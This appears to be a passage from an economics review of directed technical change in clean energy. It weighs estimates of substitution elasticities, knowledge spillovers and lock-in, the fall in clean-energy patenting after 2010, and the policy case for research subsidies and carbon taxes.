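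If the elasticity of substitution between clean and fossil energy falls as clean energy expands, the standard model would imply different policies early and late in the transition. Early on, while clean power is scarce and substitution is easy, the priority would be a large research subsidy. Near the end, when the last fossil plants are hard to replace, a lasting carbon tax would be needed.

### A much lower estimate for the whole economy

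Sousa (2025), in *The Aggregate Green Elasticity of Substitution*, objects that factories and power stations are a poor guide to the whole economy. More than half of US energy spending goes on transport, where fossil fuels still accounted for over 99% of spending in 2022. Sousa compared American states from 1990 to 2022. Because their energy mixes differ, a rise in world oil or gas prices raises the relative price of dirty energy more in some states than in others, and comparing those states shows how users respond. The estimated elasticity of substitution for the whole economy is 0.50, with no sign of an increase in the past two decades.

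An elasticity that low would mean the conflict between growth and climate goals that Hourcade and colleagues report. *Technology shocks, directed technical progress and climate change* (Grimaud and Rougé, 2025) finds another difficulty. In its model, better green technology raises emissions in the short run when the clean and dirty sectors are complements, and in many cases when they are substitutes.

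But Sousa's equation relates changes in energy use to changes in prices from one year to the next, and few people replace a car or a furnace within a year of a price rise. For electricity generation, Sousa's estimate of the elasticity is 0.52, whereas Wiskich found nearly perfect substitution. Both could be right if Sousa's estimate reflects how companies use the plants they have and Wiskich's reflects what they can build.

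Wiskich also argues that a value below 1 can't describe electricity in the long run, because under the usual formula an economy without clean power would have no electricity, however many coal plants it built.

The long-run elasticity seems the right one for judging the direction of research, because an engineer who starts designing a truck today hopes to sell it for many years to people replacing their old trucks. The short-run elasticity is a better guide to what a sudden carbon tax would cost. Hourcade and colleagues therefore have a strong case that a fast transition would be painful, but a weaker one about whether research would shift to clean energy without help. The model uses the same elasticity for both purposes. It also uses the same one for power stations and aircraft, although batteries can't yet power an airliner across an ocean.

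### Saving energy instead of replacing it

Machines and workers are poor substitutes for energy as a whole. A steel mill can't make up for a power cut by hiring more people. Jo reports that John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson, in a 2021 study of US data from 1949 to 2008, found an elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs that was not significantly different from zero. Jo and Karydas report that the same study found substitution becomes much easier in the long run, because firms respond to high prices by inventing ways to save energy.

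Suppose a factory spends $95 on workers and machines and $5 on energy, and the price of energy doubles. The factory can't do without the energy, so its energy bill rises to $10. An invention that cuts energy use by 10% now saves $1 instead of 50 cents, which attracts inventors. Once they have halved the factory's energy use, the bill is back to $5 and another 10% cut saves only 50 cents. Each success therefore shrinks the market for further research, the opposite of what happens with close substitutes.

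The lock-in argument therefore doesn't apply to energy saving. If inventors neglect it for twenty years while other technology improves, energy takes a growing share of costs, and research into saving energy becomes more profitable. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain that models of this kind settle into balanced growth, in which neither technology keeps pulling ahead of the other. The policies these models imply are therefore closer to those implied by older models, which assume a fixed schedule of progress.

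Saving energy may still be expensive. Casey (2017) modelled US energy use assuming that a firm can choose how much energy a machine needs before building it but not afterwards. In this model, meeting goals in line with international agreements would require energy prices, including tax, to be 273% higher in 2055 than without a policy. The standard approach, which sets the elasticity at 1, gives 136%. There is still a reason to tax energy early, because a wasteful machine built this year will keep wasting energy until it wears out.

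Fuel-efficient engines don't fit neatly into either case. They save energy, but they also make petrol cars cheaper to run and so harder for electric cars to displace.

### Substitutes that turn out to be harmful

Substitutes for a dirty technology can be harmful too, as happened with toxic chemicals. In 2004 an international treaty, the Stockholm Convention, banned or restricted twelve toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, including the insecticide DDT. Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Directed Technical Change*, studied more than 90,000 patent applications for substitutes, filed between 1965 and 2014, using software that predicts toxicity from a molecule's structure. They call a patent regrettable if it includes a persistent, highly toxic chemical that the treaty doesn't cover. After 2004 the number of regrettable patents rose by about 150% of its earlier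 average, relative to a comparison group.

Biggi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is path dependence, since chemists prefer to vary molecules they know and firms prefer to use the plants they have. The other is that firms followed the wording of the ban but ignored its purpose. Both seem plausible, and they suggest that the substitute that most resembles a banned chemical needs the least new research but is also likely to share its faults.

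The study's comparison group consists of safer patents from unrelated fields, which Biggi and colleagues chose because the treaty was unlikely to affect them, so the study doesn't show that the treaty favoured harmful substitutes over safe ones. Patents for safer substitutes also increased, and over the whole period they outnumbered patents for harmful ones by more than two to one. The study does show that a rule against particular products can redirect research without removing the harm. A carbon tax is less likely to have this problem because it applies to the emissions themselves, but it wouldn't discourage a substitute that does some other kind of damage.

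### When suppliers and customers have to switch together

Most hydrogen today comes from fossil fuels, so a hydrogen truck may run cleanly on fuel that was dirty to produce. This is partly why Aghion and colleagues found that a carbon tax alone may not be enough in heavy transport. Truck makers gain little from hydrogen trucks until green hydrogen is cheap, and hydrogen producers gain little from cleaner production until there are trucks that use it, though each might find it worthwhile to switch if the other already had.

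In the May 2026 version of the paper, a carbon tax of $300 a tonne, which is treated as a high estimate of the damage, leaves two stable outcomes. In one, hardly anyone switches to clean vehicles, which is where US heavy transport is now. Ruling out that outcome would take a tax of about $440. Alternatively, the government can keep the $300 tax and temporarily subsidise the development of hydrogen vehicles, which yields a gain with a present value of $3.2 trillion.

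They recommend starting with the vehicles rather than the fuel when a government can afford only a small subsidy. If trucking companies switch to hydrogen, hydrogen producers' sales rise in proportion, whereas cheaper hydrogen lowers only part of a trucking company's costs, since it also has to pay its drivers. The choice of industry matters even more when an industry mainly supplies dirty producers. Helping oil refineries clean up their own operations, for example, makes petrol more competitive and can derail the transition.

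Some evidence suggests that real industries behave this way. Aghion and colleagues found that US industries whose emissions per dollar of output changed most between 2012 and 2022 also changed their suppliers most. Industries also cut their own emissions by about 2% more for every 10% cut by the industries they trade with. Aghion and colleagues note that a common cause, such as a regulation that affects a whole supply chain, could produce the same pattern.

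The elasticity of substitution may partly depend on earlier choices. Hydrogen is a poor replacement for diesel on a road without hydrogen stations, so a study of today's trucking companies would find a low elasticity even if hydrogen trucks were excellent. In *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution?* (2024), Jo and Miftakhova let the elasticity vary with how much clean energy an economy already uses, and found that this strengthens the effect of directed technical change and speeds up the transition.

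## Whether clean research can build on fossil knowledge

Clean inventors also draw on research from other fields, although in the standard model they learn only from earlier clean research. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) gives the example of Tesla's first prototype, which engineers built by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries. The scientists at Bell Labs who invented the modern solar cell relied on what semiconductor researchers already knew about how silicon conducts electricity. Some new geothermal projects use drilling methods that oil and gas companies developed.

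These cross-technology spillovers help whichever technology is behind, because it has more to borrow. If they are strong enough, clean technology can start to catch up before it has a large market, and the technology gap no longer widens by itself. A government would then not need the "big push" that the standard model recommends, a large, temporary research subsidy.

### Catching up against market size

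Donald measures spillovers by the share of a technology's knowledge that comes from other technologies. Suppose clean inventors draw 20% of their knowledge from dirty technology, and dirty inventors draw 10% of theirs from clean technology. If dirty technology is 2.5 times as productive as clean, a clean scientist achieves 20% more than if the two technologies were equally productive, since 2.5 to the power 0.2 is 1.20. A dirty scientist achieves 9% less. Together, these effects make clean research about 32% more productive than dirty research.

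The market size effect works against this, because dirty inventors have more customers. In a version with only two technologies, Donald shows that dirty technology is locked in if

Φ < h × (1 − α) × (ε − 1)

Φ (phi) is the sum of the two shares, 0.3 in the example. As before, ε is the elasticity of substitution, and α is the share of income that goes to inputs other than labour. The exponent h describes how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Donald sets it at 0.5, based on studies of patents and research spending, so doubling the number of scientists yields 41% more inventions. With α at 0.4 and ε at 1.86, the right-hand side is 0.26, so the example economy narrowly avoids lock-in.

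Without lock-in, the ratio of clean to fossil technology settles at a stable level, but clean technology may still stay behind forever if nobody intervenes. Even a modest carbon price or subsidy shifts that level, whereas under lock-in a policy that is too weak achieves almost nothing.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous give the condition for the 2012 model with spillovers added, which is the same inequality without h because scientists in that model face no diminishing returns. With an elasticity of 3 and α at one third, the two shares would have to add up to more than 1.33. With an elasticity of 10 they would have to add up to more than 6, which is impossible because two shares can't total more than 2.

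### What patent citations show

To measure how much each technology borrows from the others, Donald sorted US patents into five groups: clean transport, dirty transport, clean electricity, dirty electricity, and general technology, which covers everything else. If 10% of the citations in clean transport patents are to dirty transport patents, the model assumes that clean transport draws 10% of its knowledge from dirty transport.

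Patents for clean and dirty vehicles cite each other a fair amount, as expected for similar machines. Solar panels and coal plants have less in common, and clean electricity patents instead cite general technology unusually often. All four energy and transport groups rely heavily on general technology, while 98.5% of the citations in general patents are to other general patents.

With five technologies, the test for lock-in is the ratio of the most persistent gap between technologies to its size a year earlier. If the ratio is above 1, the gap grows and the leading technology stays ahead. Donald gets 0.992 with the measured spillovers and 1.01 without them. Lock-in would return if the spillovers were 60% as strong as measured, or if the elasticity of substitution were 2.43 instead of 1.86. Both thresholds correspond to a Φ of about 0.43 in the simpler formula. Without diminishing returns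 to research, the right-hand side of that formula would be 0.52 and dirty technology would be locked in, so the result depends on diminishing returns as well as on spillovers.

General technology matters more here than the Tesla example suggests, because it could let clean technology escape lock-in even if fossil knowledge were useless to it. Suppose clean and dirty inventors never learn from each other, but both draw 40% of their knowledge from general technology. Whichever group is further behind gains more from it, and the effect on the gap is the same as if Φ were 0.4. It may well be true that little fossil knowledge transfers to clean research, as the car industry study suggests, but that isn't enough to establish lock-in, because clean inventors can also catch up by borrowing from electronics, chemistry and computing.

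Donald also shows that a shortage of new ideas has a similar effect. If research gets harder as a field advances, the field that is behind has easier discoveries left to make. The diminishing returns that Popp found in energy patents would therefore make lock-in less likely.

### How far citations can stand for knowledge

Patents cite earlier patents to show what is new, and patent office examiners add some of those citations. When Donald counts only the citations that applicants added, the test number rises from 0.992 to 0.996. That still rules out lock-in, but the most persistent gap then takes about 170 years to halve instead of 86. By the simpler formula, an elasticity of about 2.2 would then be enough to produce lock-in.

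Patent citations also miss knowledge that people gain from experience or from scientific journals. An engineer who has spent years designing car bodies can use that experience on an electric car without citing a patent. Citations may therefore understate the spillovers.

A more serious difficulty is that citation shares measure where knowledge comes from, not how much it helps. A battery patent might cite five general patents out of habit and one battery patent that made the invention possible. The model would then give general technology five times as much weight as battery technology.

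Donald checked the measure against data on four technologies from 1980 to 2023. For a given amount of research spending, a technology produced more patents when the technologies it cites offered more knowledge to build on. The result held when the analysis used only the variation from differences in research costs across US states. This is evidence that spillovers exist, but four technologies are too few to establish their size, and the usual corrections for statistical error are unreliable with so few groups.

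The other check compares Donald's model with data from the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2021, the share of hybrid and electric vehicles among new US cars and light trucks rose from 2.4% to 9.8%, and the share of electricity from non-fossil sources rose from 30% to 39%. The model reproduces both increases fairly closely, although it was not fitted to them. A version without spillovers wrongly predicts that dirty technology would have strengthened its position.

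That is evidence for spillovers, but anything else that helped clean technology in those years could also explain the increase. One possibility is support from foreign governments, such as the guaranteed prices that Germany and China paid for solar power. Donald replies that solar prices had been falling steadily since the 1950s, long before those policies. This reply doesn't cover clean cars, most of which were hybrids early in the decade and still had a petrol engine.

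### Fast change or large change

Donald's most novel result is that a policy can change the direction of innovation quickly or by a large amount in the long run, but not both. Strong spillovers help clean technology catch up, but later they also help dirty technology keep up with it. Weak spillovers let the favoured technology build a large lead, but much more slowly.

The two-technology formulas show how this works. Suppose the economy has settled at a stable ratio, and the government then introduces a permanent 43% subsidy for clean research, which is what a 30% tax credit amounts to. Using Donald's other values, clean technology's quality relative to dirty technology would rise as follows:

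| Combined spillovers (Φ) | After 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run | Time to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7% | 41% | 70 times as high | 410 years |
| 0.43 (as measured) | 7% | 36% | 2.8 times as high | 100 years |
| 0.86 | 7% | 23% | 1.3 times as high | 28 years |

The early gains are almost identical, so a government that cares about the next ten years has little reason to mind which row applies. Strong spillovers make the transition "fast" only in that it ends sooner, because there is less change to come.

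Donald then used the full model to study the 30% tax credit together with a carbon price of $51 a tonne, which the Biden administration used as an estimate of the damage from emissions. In the long run, the relative quality of clean technology ends up about 2.5 times as high as it would otherwise be in transport, and 2.7 times as high in electricity. Donald reports these increases as 92% and 99%, which are differences in logarithms. Transport takes 83 years to get halfway, and electricity takes 97.

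Emissions respond much sooner, because the carbon price reduces fossil fuel use straight away. In 2035 they are 47% lower than without the policy. If spillovers were twice as strong, the halfway times would fall to 18 and 22 years, but the cut in 2035 would rise only to 50%.

With no spillovers, the same policy eventually switches electricity to clean technology but leaves transport locked into fossil technology. Even a carbon price of $190 isn't enough to switch transport, because clean vehicles start so far behind.

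The halfway times are less certain than they look, because a small change in the inputs changes the speed a lot when the test number is this close to 1. In Donald's 2023 draft they were 121 and 127 years. In both drafts, though, the halfway point is most of a century away or further.

### How much support clean research should get

An inventor in Donald's model earns a profit for one year, while society benefits from the improvement forever. The common innovation wedge is the part of this difference that is the same for every technology. If carbon had the right price and no knowledge passed between technologies, every technology would in the long run get a subsidy equal to 100% of the wedge. The number of scientists is fixed, so equal subsidies wouldn't move any of them to a different technology. The important question is whether clean research gets more or less than 100%.

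Without spillovers, the best policy is a big push, with subsidies that start at 348% for clean transport and 210% for clean electricity and fall to 100% over the first century. With the measured spillovers, the best subsidies average 38% for transport and 66% for electricity over the same century, so clean research gets less support than research in general.

One reason is that clean research is no longer the only way to prepare for a clean economy. Better electronics today will lead to better solar panels later. The other reason is that few inventors outside clean technology build on clean research. Donald scores each technology by how much other research depends on it, directly or through intermediate steps, and the scores add up to 100. Clean transport scores 0.67 but eventually earns 4.9% of the economy's income, while clean electricity scores 1 and eventually earns 3.1%. These technologies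 are useful for making things without pollution, which the carbon price already rewards.

Today's low score might simply reflect how young clean technology is. Donald also tried a version in which other inventors rely on clean technology more as it improves. In that version, the best subsidies start near 100% and rise over time, which is more generous but still the opposite of a big push.

All this assumes a carbon price equal to the full damage from emissions. If the price is only a tenth of that, the best clean subsidies rise by 20 to 30 percentage points, and the loss equals 1.49% of consumption at a discount rate of 0.1%. With no carbon price, the loss is almost 100%, because the government has to stop fossil research and clean research by itself does little to reduce emissions. A 10% improvement in clean electricity cuts emissions by only about 3%, since it also makes the economy richer,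 which increases demand for energy. But at a discount rate of 1.5%, the loss without a carbon price is only 0.87%.

### Two other models with spillovers

*Climate Policy and Innovation* (Fried 2016, final version 2018) also lets lagging technologies catch up. Scientists in a field become more productive the further its technology falls behind the average for the whole economy. A single number sets the strength of this effect: at 0, the model has the full path dependence of the 2012 model, and at 1, past work in a field gives it no advantage. Fried chose 0.5 without estimating it, so the model can show what spillovers would do but not how strong they are. Fossil and green energy each have a weight of about 1% in the average, so nearly all the borrowed knowledge comes from outside the energy sector, much as in Donald's model.

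Fried included spillovers because US companies have done substantial amounts of both fossil and green research since the 1970s, while in the 2012 model one kind eventually disappears. This is weaker evidence for spillovers than it seems, because even under lock-in, diminishing returns would keep some research going in the losing field for a long time, as Fried acknowledges in a footnote. The paper also notes that oil companies were the first large buyers of solar cells, which they used to light offshore rigs, but this example is more about demand than knowledge.

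The model's other settings come from the oil crises of the 1970s, which raised energy prices much as a carbon tax would. Fried finds that a carbon tax of $24.50 a tonne would cut US emissions by 30% by 2030. If innovation could not respond, the tax would have to be $30.30 to achieve the same cut. By 2030, the $24.50 tax raises green innovation by 50% and cuts fossil innovation by 60%. So a moderate tax can redirect a lot of research without a research subsidy, at least if spillovers are as strong as Fried assumes.

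Hart's *To Everything There Is a Season* (2019) falls between Donald and the standard view. In its model, the best subsidy for clean research is substantial at first and then declines, while the carbon tax keeps rising without limit. The tax is far more important, since a government that can't subsidise research still gets 91% of the possible benefits, while one that can't tax emissions gets only 36%. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous say research subsidies matter less here than in the 2012 model partly because of spillovers.

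The dispute over a big push is therefore partly about how much spillovers weaken the case for one. Campiglio, Spiganti and Wiskich (2024) describe the usual recommendation as a rising carbon tax with a generous but temporary subsidy for clean research, citing Hart in support. Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) also allow some spillovers in their model, through occasional breakthroughs, and still recommend a very large initial subsidy.

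### Whether clean patents help other inventors more

Other citation evidence seems to contradict Donald's low scores for clean technology. In *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013) compared patents in energy production, cars, fuel and lighting, and found that later patents cite clean ones 43% more often than dirty ones. The patents that cite clean ones are also more prominent. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude that clean research deserves more public support. In a later version of the paper, which covers energy production and transport and also counts indirect citations, they again find a difference of 43% after allowing for many other differences between patents.

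Both findings can be right. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compare the average clean patent with the average dirty one. Donald compares the knowledge that clean technology as a whole provides with the size of its market, and judges the result against the rest of the economy. Clean patents could be cited more than dirty ones and still provide less knowledge to other fields than their share of income would suggest. The 43% also includes citations from one clean patent to another, which don't benefit other technologies.

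Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the citation advantage of clean inventions partly to their wider uses and partly to their novelty, since dirty inventions tend to be small improvements on old ones. The advantage from novelty may not last, because clean technology will also reach a stage of small improvements. Neither explanation helps to decide whether dirty technology is locked in. A high citation count shows that others use clean research, but it doesn't show whether clean researchers can draw on others' work, which they need to do for clean technology to catch up.

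Martin and Verhoeven's *Knowledge spillovers from clean innovation* uses patents to estimate the return on public research support in each field. Supporting clean innovation yields global returns one-eighth higher than those from a policy that favours no field. That is an argument for some extra support, but hardly for triple the normal subsidy. Only a modest part of the return stays in the country that pays, so each government has a reason to leave the spending to others.

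### What is left of the case for early action

The evidence puts the need for a big push in doubt, but it does not support Donald's stronger conclusion that one is neither necessary nor desirable. The answer depends on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below about 2.4, and the estimates fall on both sides. The value of 1.86 comes from the electricity study by Papageorgiou and colleagues, which Wiskich has questioned. Jo's range for French factories includes values above and below the threshold, and Sousa's figure for the whole US economy is low enough to rule out lock-in even without spillovers.

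Lock-in seems most likely in electricity, where clean and fossil power are the closest substitutes, but clean technology is also less far behind there than in transport. In Donald's model run without spillovers, a $51 carbon price and a 30% tax credit were enough to switch electricity to clean power. Transport would need a much larger push if it is locked in, but lock-in is less likely there because clean and fossil technologies are probably harder to substitute. Poor coordination between industries could still keep heavy transport on fossil fuels, though the hydrogen study, which Donald co-wrote, also concludes that well-aimed support can avoid the need for a big push.

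Delay does less lasting damage if there is no lock-in. With the measured spillovers in the table, starting the subsidy 20 years late leaves clean technology's relative quality 13% lower in year 20, 7% lower in year 100 and 4% lower in year 200. In the standard model, the same delay leaves clean productivity 33% lower forever. Spillovers therefore weaken the argument most where it claims that each year of waiting permanently widens the gap.

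The slowness of the transition may be a separate reason to start early. If clean technology needs most of a century to get halfway to its new level, a government that wants the benefit by 2100 has to start soon. Donald doesn't make this argument, but it follows from the halfway times. It doesn't require the policy to be large at first, but the policy does have to last, because without lock-in clean technology never reaches a point where it keeps its gains unaided. If a government ended the subsidy, the ratio would drift back towards its old level about as slowly as it had risen.

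Spillovers also change which policy most needs to start early. In the standard model, most early action is research, and emission cuts can follow later. In the models of Donald and Hart, the carbon price is the main policy, and it lowers emissions within a few years even though the technology takes generations to change.

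## Why clean energy patenting fell after 2010

Clean energy patenting grew for two decades, then fell after 2010 in most of the countries that lead in clean technology. If each field builds on its own past, patenting should have kept growing, because inventors had more earlier work to build on than ever before. Policy also supported clean energy. Germany had guaranteed prices for renewable electricity since 2000, and the European Union had charged large polluters for carbon since 2005.

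### How large the fall was

Dugoua and Moscona count inventions with patent applications in at least two countries, a rough test of quality. Clean inventions peaked in 2011 or 2012 and reached a low in 2014. They fell by about 11% at the Japanese patent office, 8.6% at the European one, 2.8% at the Chinese one and 2% at the American one. The fall affected solar power, wind power, batteries and many other technologies, while hydrogen and fuel cells had already peaked in the mid-2000s. By 2020 each of these offices received more clean filings than before the fall, though Japan's recovery was weak. Fossil patenting kept rising until about 2015 and then levelled off or declined.

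Other counts show a much deeper fall. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) counts patents for renewable, nuclear and biofuel energy, but not batteries or electricity grids. American inventors filed 2,955 of these at the US patent office in 2009, 1,755 in 2013 and 860 in 2016, a fall of 71% in seven years. *Cleantech patent applications plummet, sparking fears for innovation* (Climate Home News, 2019) reported a 77% fall in patented inventions for power generation, from 1,256 in 2011 to 285 in 2018. Early counts usually miss recent inventions, because patent offices take about 18 months to publish an application. But health and communications patents grew steadily over the same period, so slow publication is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

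The counts probably differ so much because they cover different technologies. Dugoua and Moscona include batteries and electric vehicles, which have become a very large part of clean patenting. Their total could therefore dip slightly and recover even if patents for generating clean electricity fell by more than half. The fall in generation patents is harder to explain than the dip in the total.

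### Cheap gas

Acemoglu and colleagues blame much of the decline in clean energy patenting on shale gas. Better drilling methods raised US shale gas production more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018, and gas overtook coal as the main fuel for American power plants. Since gas emits much less carbon than coal for the same electricity, emissions fell. But cheap gas also made renewable power less competitive and so less attractive to inventors.

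The model has three kinds of electricity (coal, gas and green) with an elasticity of substitution of 1.86. Fossil electricity needs both a power plant and fuel. Scientists choose between improving fossil plants, which helps both coal and gas, and improving green technology. Drilling and mining technology improves on a fixed schedule.

The paper's cost figures for 2006 to 2010 show roughly how a gas boom redirects research. For every $100 that customers spent on green electricity, about $47 went to coal plants and $21 to gas plants, not counting fuel. Gas electricity cost $78 per megawatt-hour, of which $61.50 was fuel. If the cost of extracting gas halves, the price drops to about $47, and customers buy about 2.5 times as much gas power relative to green power. Spending on gas plants then rises from $21 to $53 for every $100 spent on green electricity. This expands the market for fossil plants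 from about two-thirds the size of the green market to the same size. Scientists shift their research toward fossil plants as that market grows, and their improvements later attract more customers.

In the full model, the boom cuts emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5% within five years and raises electricity use by 8%, so total emissions fall by 4.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the 11.5% with an actual fall of 11.4%, but the 11.4% is for total emissions. The model seems to overstate how much extra electricity people used.

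From about 2023, emissions in the model are higher than they would have been without the boom, and by 2100 the difference is 30% to 35%. The remaining results depend on the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that raised the effective subsidy for green electricity from 3% or 4% to about 20%. The table compares a future without the law with one in which it lasts forever, at a discount rate of 1%. It expresses gains and losses as equivalent changes in yearly consumption.

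| | Without the law | With the law made permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run direction of research | Fossil | Green, after a delay |
| Loss from the gas boom | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Loss if warming does about twice the damage | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Gain from switching to the best policy | 3.3% | 1.4% |

Without the law, the boom pushes the United States into what Acemoglu and colleagues call a fossil-fuel trap, in which research never moves to green technology, although it would have without the boom. The best subsidy for green research would be about 70% even with no boom. The boom raises it by another 25 percentage points in the early decades but hardly changes the best carbon tax. With both the subsidy and the tax in place, cheap gas makes the country better off. Most of the loss in the table is harm to other countries, and if the US government ignored that harm, the boom would be roughly neutral.

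The evidence that gas prices influence what inventors work on comes from 32 countries between 1978 and 2016. When a country's gas price was 10% lower, its inventors' ratio of green to fossil patents was about 2.5% lower two years later. At that rate, halving the gas price would lower the ratio by 16%. The actual US ratio fell by 31%, from 1.47 in 2006–10 to 1.02 in 2011–15. Acemoglu and colleagues didn't fit their model to these figures, but it produces nearly the whole fall, from 1.52 to 1.08. Inventors in the model respond about twice as strongly as the 32-country estimate suggests. That estimate may be too low, because it leaves out any response that all countries shared. Acemoglu and colleagues describe it as a correlation that other causes could affect.

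A bigger problem for the gas explanation is that green patenting also fell sharply relative to fossil patenting in France and Germany, which don't produce shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that European inventors sell worldwide and that Europe's own gas market was changing, partly because of a new pipeline from Russia. They also note that the fall began slightly earlier in the United States and Canada, as their account predicts. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the effect of gas hard to distinguish from that of anything else that affected world markets around 2010.

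The case for a permanent trap is less convincing than the case for a delay. The model has no spillovers between fossil and green research. Donald's model, which uses the same elasticity of substitution and the same diminishing returns to research, includes measured spillovers, and they are just enough to prevent lock-in. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a case in which drilling and mining improve slowly. Fuel then becomes so expensive that research eventually moves to green technology, and the boom only delays that shift.

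### Missing storage

In *Charging the Transition*, Alsina-Pujols and Hovdahl (2026) show that better renewable technology can make further renewable research less attractive when energy storage lags behind. They call this indirect path dependency and propose it as an explanation for the fall in renewable patenting. The gas account, by contrast, assumes that better renewable technology always makes further renewable research more attractive.

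An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that reliable solar power needs panels and batteries in fixed proportions, and that a package costs $100, with $40 for panels and $60 for batteries. If panels become 20% cheaper, the package costs $92. With an elasticity of 1.86, customers then buy about 17% more packages relative to fossil power. Spending on panels still falls, from $40 to about $37, which leaves a smaller market for the next improvement. If panels had accounted for $80 of the original $100, spending on them would have risen to about $89. Progress in panels therefore encourages more research on panels only if storage is cheap enough.

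In the example, spending on batteries rises from $60 to $70, which should attract inventors to storage. Hovdahl, in *Directed Technical Change and the Energy Transition*, reports that storage patents increased after 2010 despite little public support. Dugoua and Moscona find a dip in battery patents between 2011 and 2014, so the increase may not have been steady. Hovdahl concludes that the lack of support for storage research explains some of the fall in green patenting.

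Alsina-Pujols and Hovdahl fitted their model to the US economy and estimate that halving the productivity gap between storage and renewables would raise yearly welfare by 1%. They find that policy should prioritize storage over renewables, and that models without storage overestimate what climate policy can achieve. This changes the advice for an early push on clean energy, because subsidizing only solar and wind research could widen the gap that discourages inventors.

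A lack of storage seems to explain weak renewable research in the late 2010s better than it explains the sudden fall at the start of the decade. Wind and solar supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity in 2010, too little for most grids to need much storage. Wiskich's data to 2020 also show little sign that building more wind and solar made them worse at replacing fossil plants. Inventors may, however, have expected the problem before it arrived.

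### Money, subsidies, maturity and China

Dugoua and Moscona think several causes reinforced one another, including a collapse in finance. Investors in young clean-energy companies lost more than half of the money they put in between 2006 and 2011, and by 2013 this kind of investment had fallen by over 80%. Banks also lent less after the 2008 financial crisis, and Dugoua and Moscona cite research showing that tight credit reduced green patenting more than other patenting. That makes sense if, as Noailly and Smeets found, the growth in renewable patents had come mainly from new specialised firms, which have little money of their own.

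Government support for clean energy was also becoming less reliable. Germany and Spain cut the subsidies that had created a mass market for solar panels, and the 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen went badly. Since solar and wind companies sell abroad, cuts in a few large markets could discourage inventors even in countries whose own policies had not changed.

The field may also have matured. Axios (2019) reported that an analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the OECD suggested companies patent less as a technology matures. They may focus instead on cheaper manufacturing, which they can keep secret. Solar cells fit this explanation well. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) reports that patenting for standard silicon cells has fallen since 2010, while perovskites, a newer class of materials, now account for over 70% of solar cell patents. But patenting dipped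 at about the same time for technologies at very different stages of development, which are unlikely to have all matured together.

Part of the fall may reflect a shift in patenting to China. Chinese clean patenting grew throughout the dip when the count includes inventions patented in only one country, and by 2020 nearly 70% of the world's clean inventions were filed at the Chinese patent office. The quality of these Chinese filings is disputed. Local governments paid companies for filing patents until 2021, and the Chinese office granted only about half of the clean applications from 2017, compared with 89% at the US office. Chinese factories also sold large numbers of cheap solar panels around the world, which left American and European manufacturers with less money for research. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this competition was the main cause of the fall in the United States, because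 American wind patents fell just as solar patents did.

Patent counts alone can't separate these explanations. Data on research spending would help, because companies with mature products might keep spending on improvements they don't patent, whereas cheap gas or lost subsidies should reduce spending. Researchers could also compare companies by where they sold before 2008, as the car industry study did. Cheap gas should have hurt companies selling mainly in North America, and subsidy cuts should have hurt those selling mainly in Germany and Spain. If finance was the problem, young companies should have cut back more than established ones in the same market. If storage was the problem, the fall should have been smaller among companies that sold to places like Norway, where hydroelectric reservoirs can already make up for calm or cloudy days.

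On present evidence, a shared shock to finance, subsidies and energy prices best explains why patenting dipped in so many technologies at once and recovered within a few years. It explains the deeper fall in renewable electricity patents less well. Technological maturity and cheap gas probably contributed to that fall, and storage may have prolonged it.

### Did the early push sustain itself?

The fall in patenting is consistent with the standard model, in which policy support has to last until clean technology can compete without it. In 2010, clean technology couldn't yet do that in most places. But the fall is evidence against a looser version of the argument, in which accumulated knowledge is enough to keep research going. The car industry study had already suggested that clean patenting responds more to fuel prices than to past patents.

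Fossil patenting then stagnated and clean patenting recovered. This fits the standard model less well, because in that model clean research doesn't recover unaided if support ends too early. Spillovers from other fields could explain the recovery, but so could new support, especially in China, where the government was paying for both research and factories. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that clean research had become self-sustaining.

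The IEA reports that energy's share of all patents rose in 2023, and that storage accounted for 40% of energy patents, apparently the largest share any energy technology has ever had. Chinese inventors doubled their international energy patents between 2020 and 2023, to twice the number from the United States, Japan or Europe. In 2010 Japan filed half of the world's patents for cathode materials, a key part of lithium-ion batteries, and China filed 4%. By 2022 Japan's share was below 10% and China's was almost 40%. Japan's early start had a lasting effect, since it still specialises in batteries more than any other major economy, but China started later with more money and overtook it.

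The effects of an early push can thus last worldwide even if they fade in the country that paid for it. The shale gas model can't show this, because it treats American power technology as the product of American research. If US support lapsed, American companies could still buy better batteries and solar panels from abroad, trade barriers permitting, and the country might switch to clean power without doing much of the research.

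Recent cuts in the United States will show how well clean research survives a loss of support. In July 2025 Congress cut short the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for wind and solar power, so the model's assumption that the law is permanent no longer holds. According to the IEA, the federal budget for energy research fell by 8% in 2025, and the government paused or cancelled some spending already budgeted. The model suggests that such a reversal could be harmful, but Acemoglu and colleagues didn't simulate a law that lasts only a few years.

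It is too early to see how the government's withdrawal has affected patents. The IEA's 2026 report has final patent figures only up to 2023, so a similar count for 2026 may not appear until about 2029. Even then, a fall could have other causes. Private investment in new energy companies shrank for the third year running in 2025, to $27 billion, partly because investors preferred AI companies. Comparing technologies would be more informative than looking at the total. If American research on wind and solar did not decline without the tax credits, now that both are much cheaper than in 2010, that would be better evidence of a self-sustaining push than anything in the record so far.

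## Cost falls that come from production rather than research

Patents record only part of how solar power and batteries became cheap. Manufacturers also learn by running their factories. Workers break fewer silicon wafers, engineers find steps they can skip, and suppliers design better equipment once orders are large enough. When this learning by doing is strong, a government can make later action cheaper by buying early, even if it funds no research. Goulder and Mathai showed that learning by doing justifies earlier emission cuts only if each purchase lowers later costs enough.

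### The experience curve

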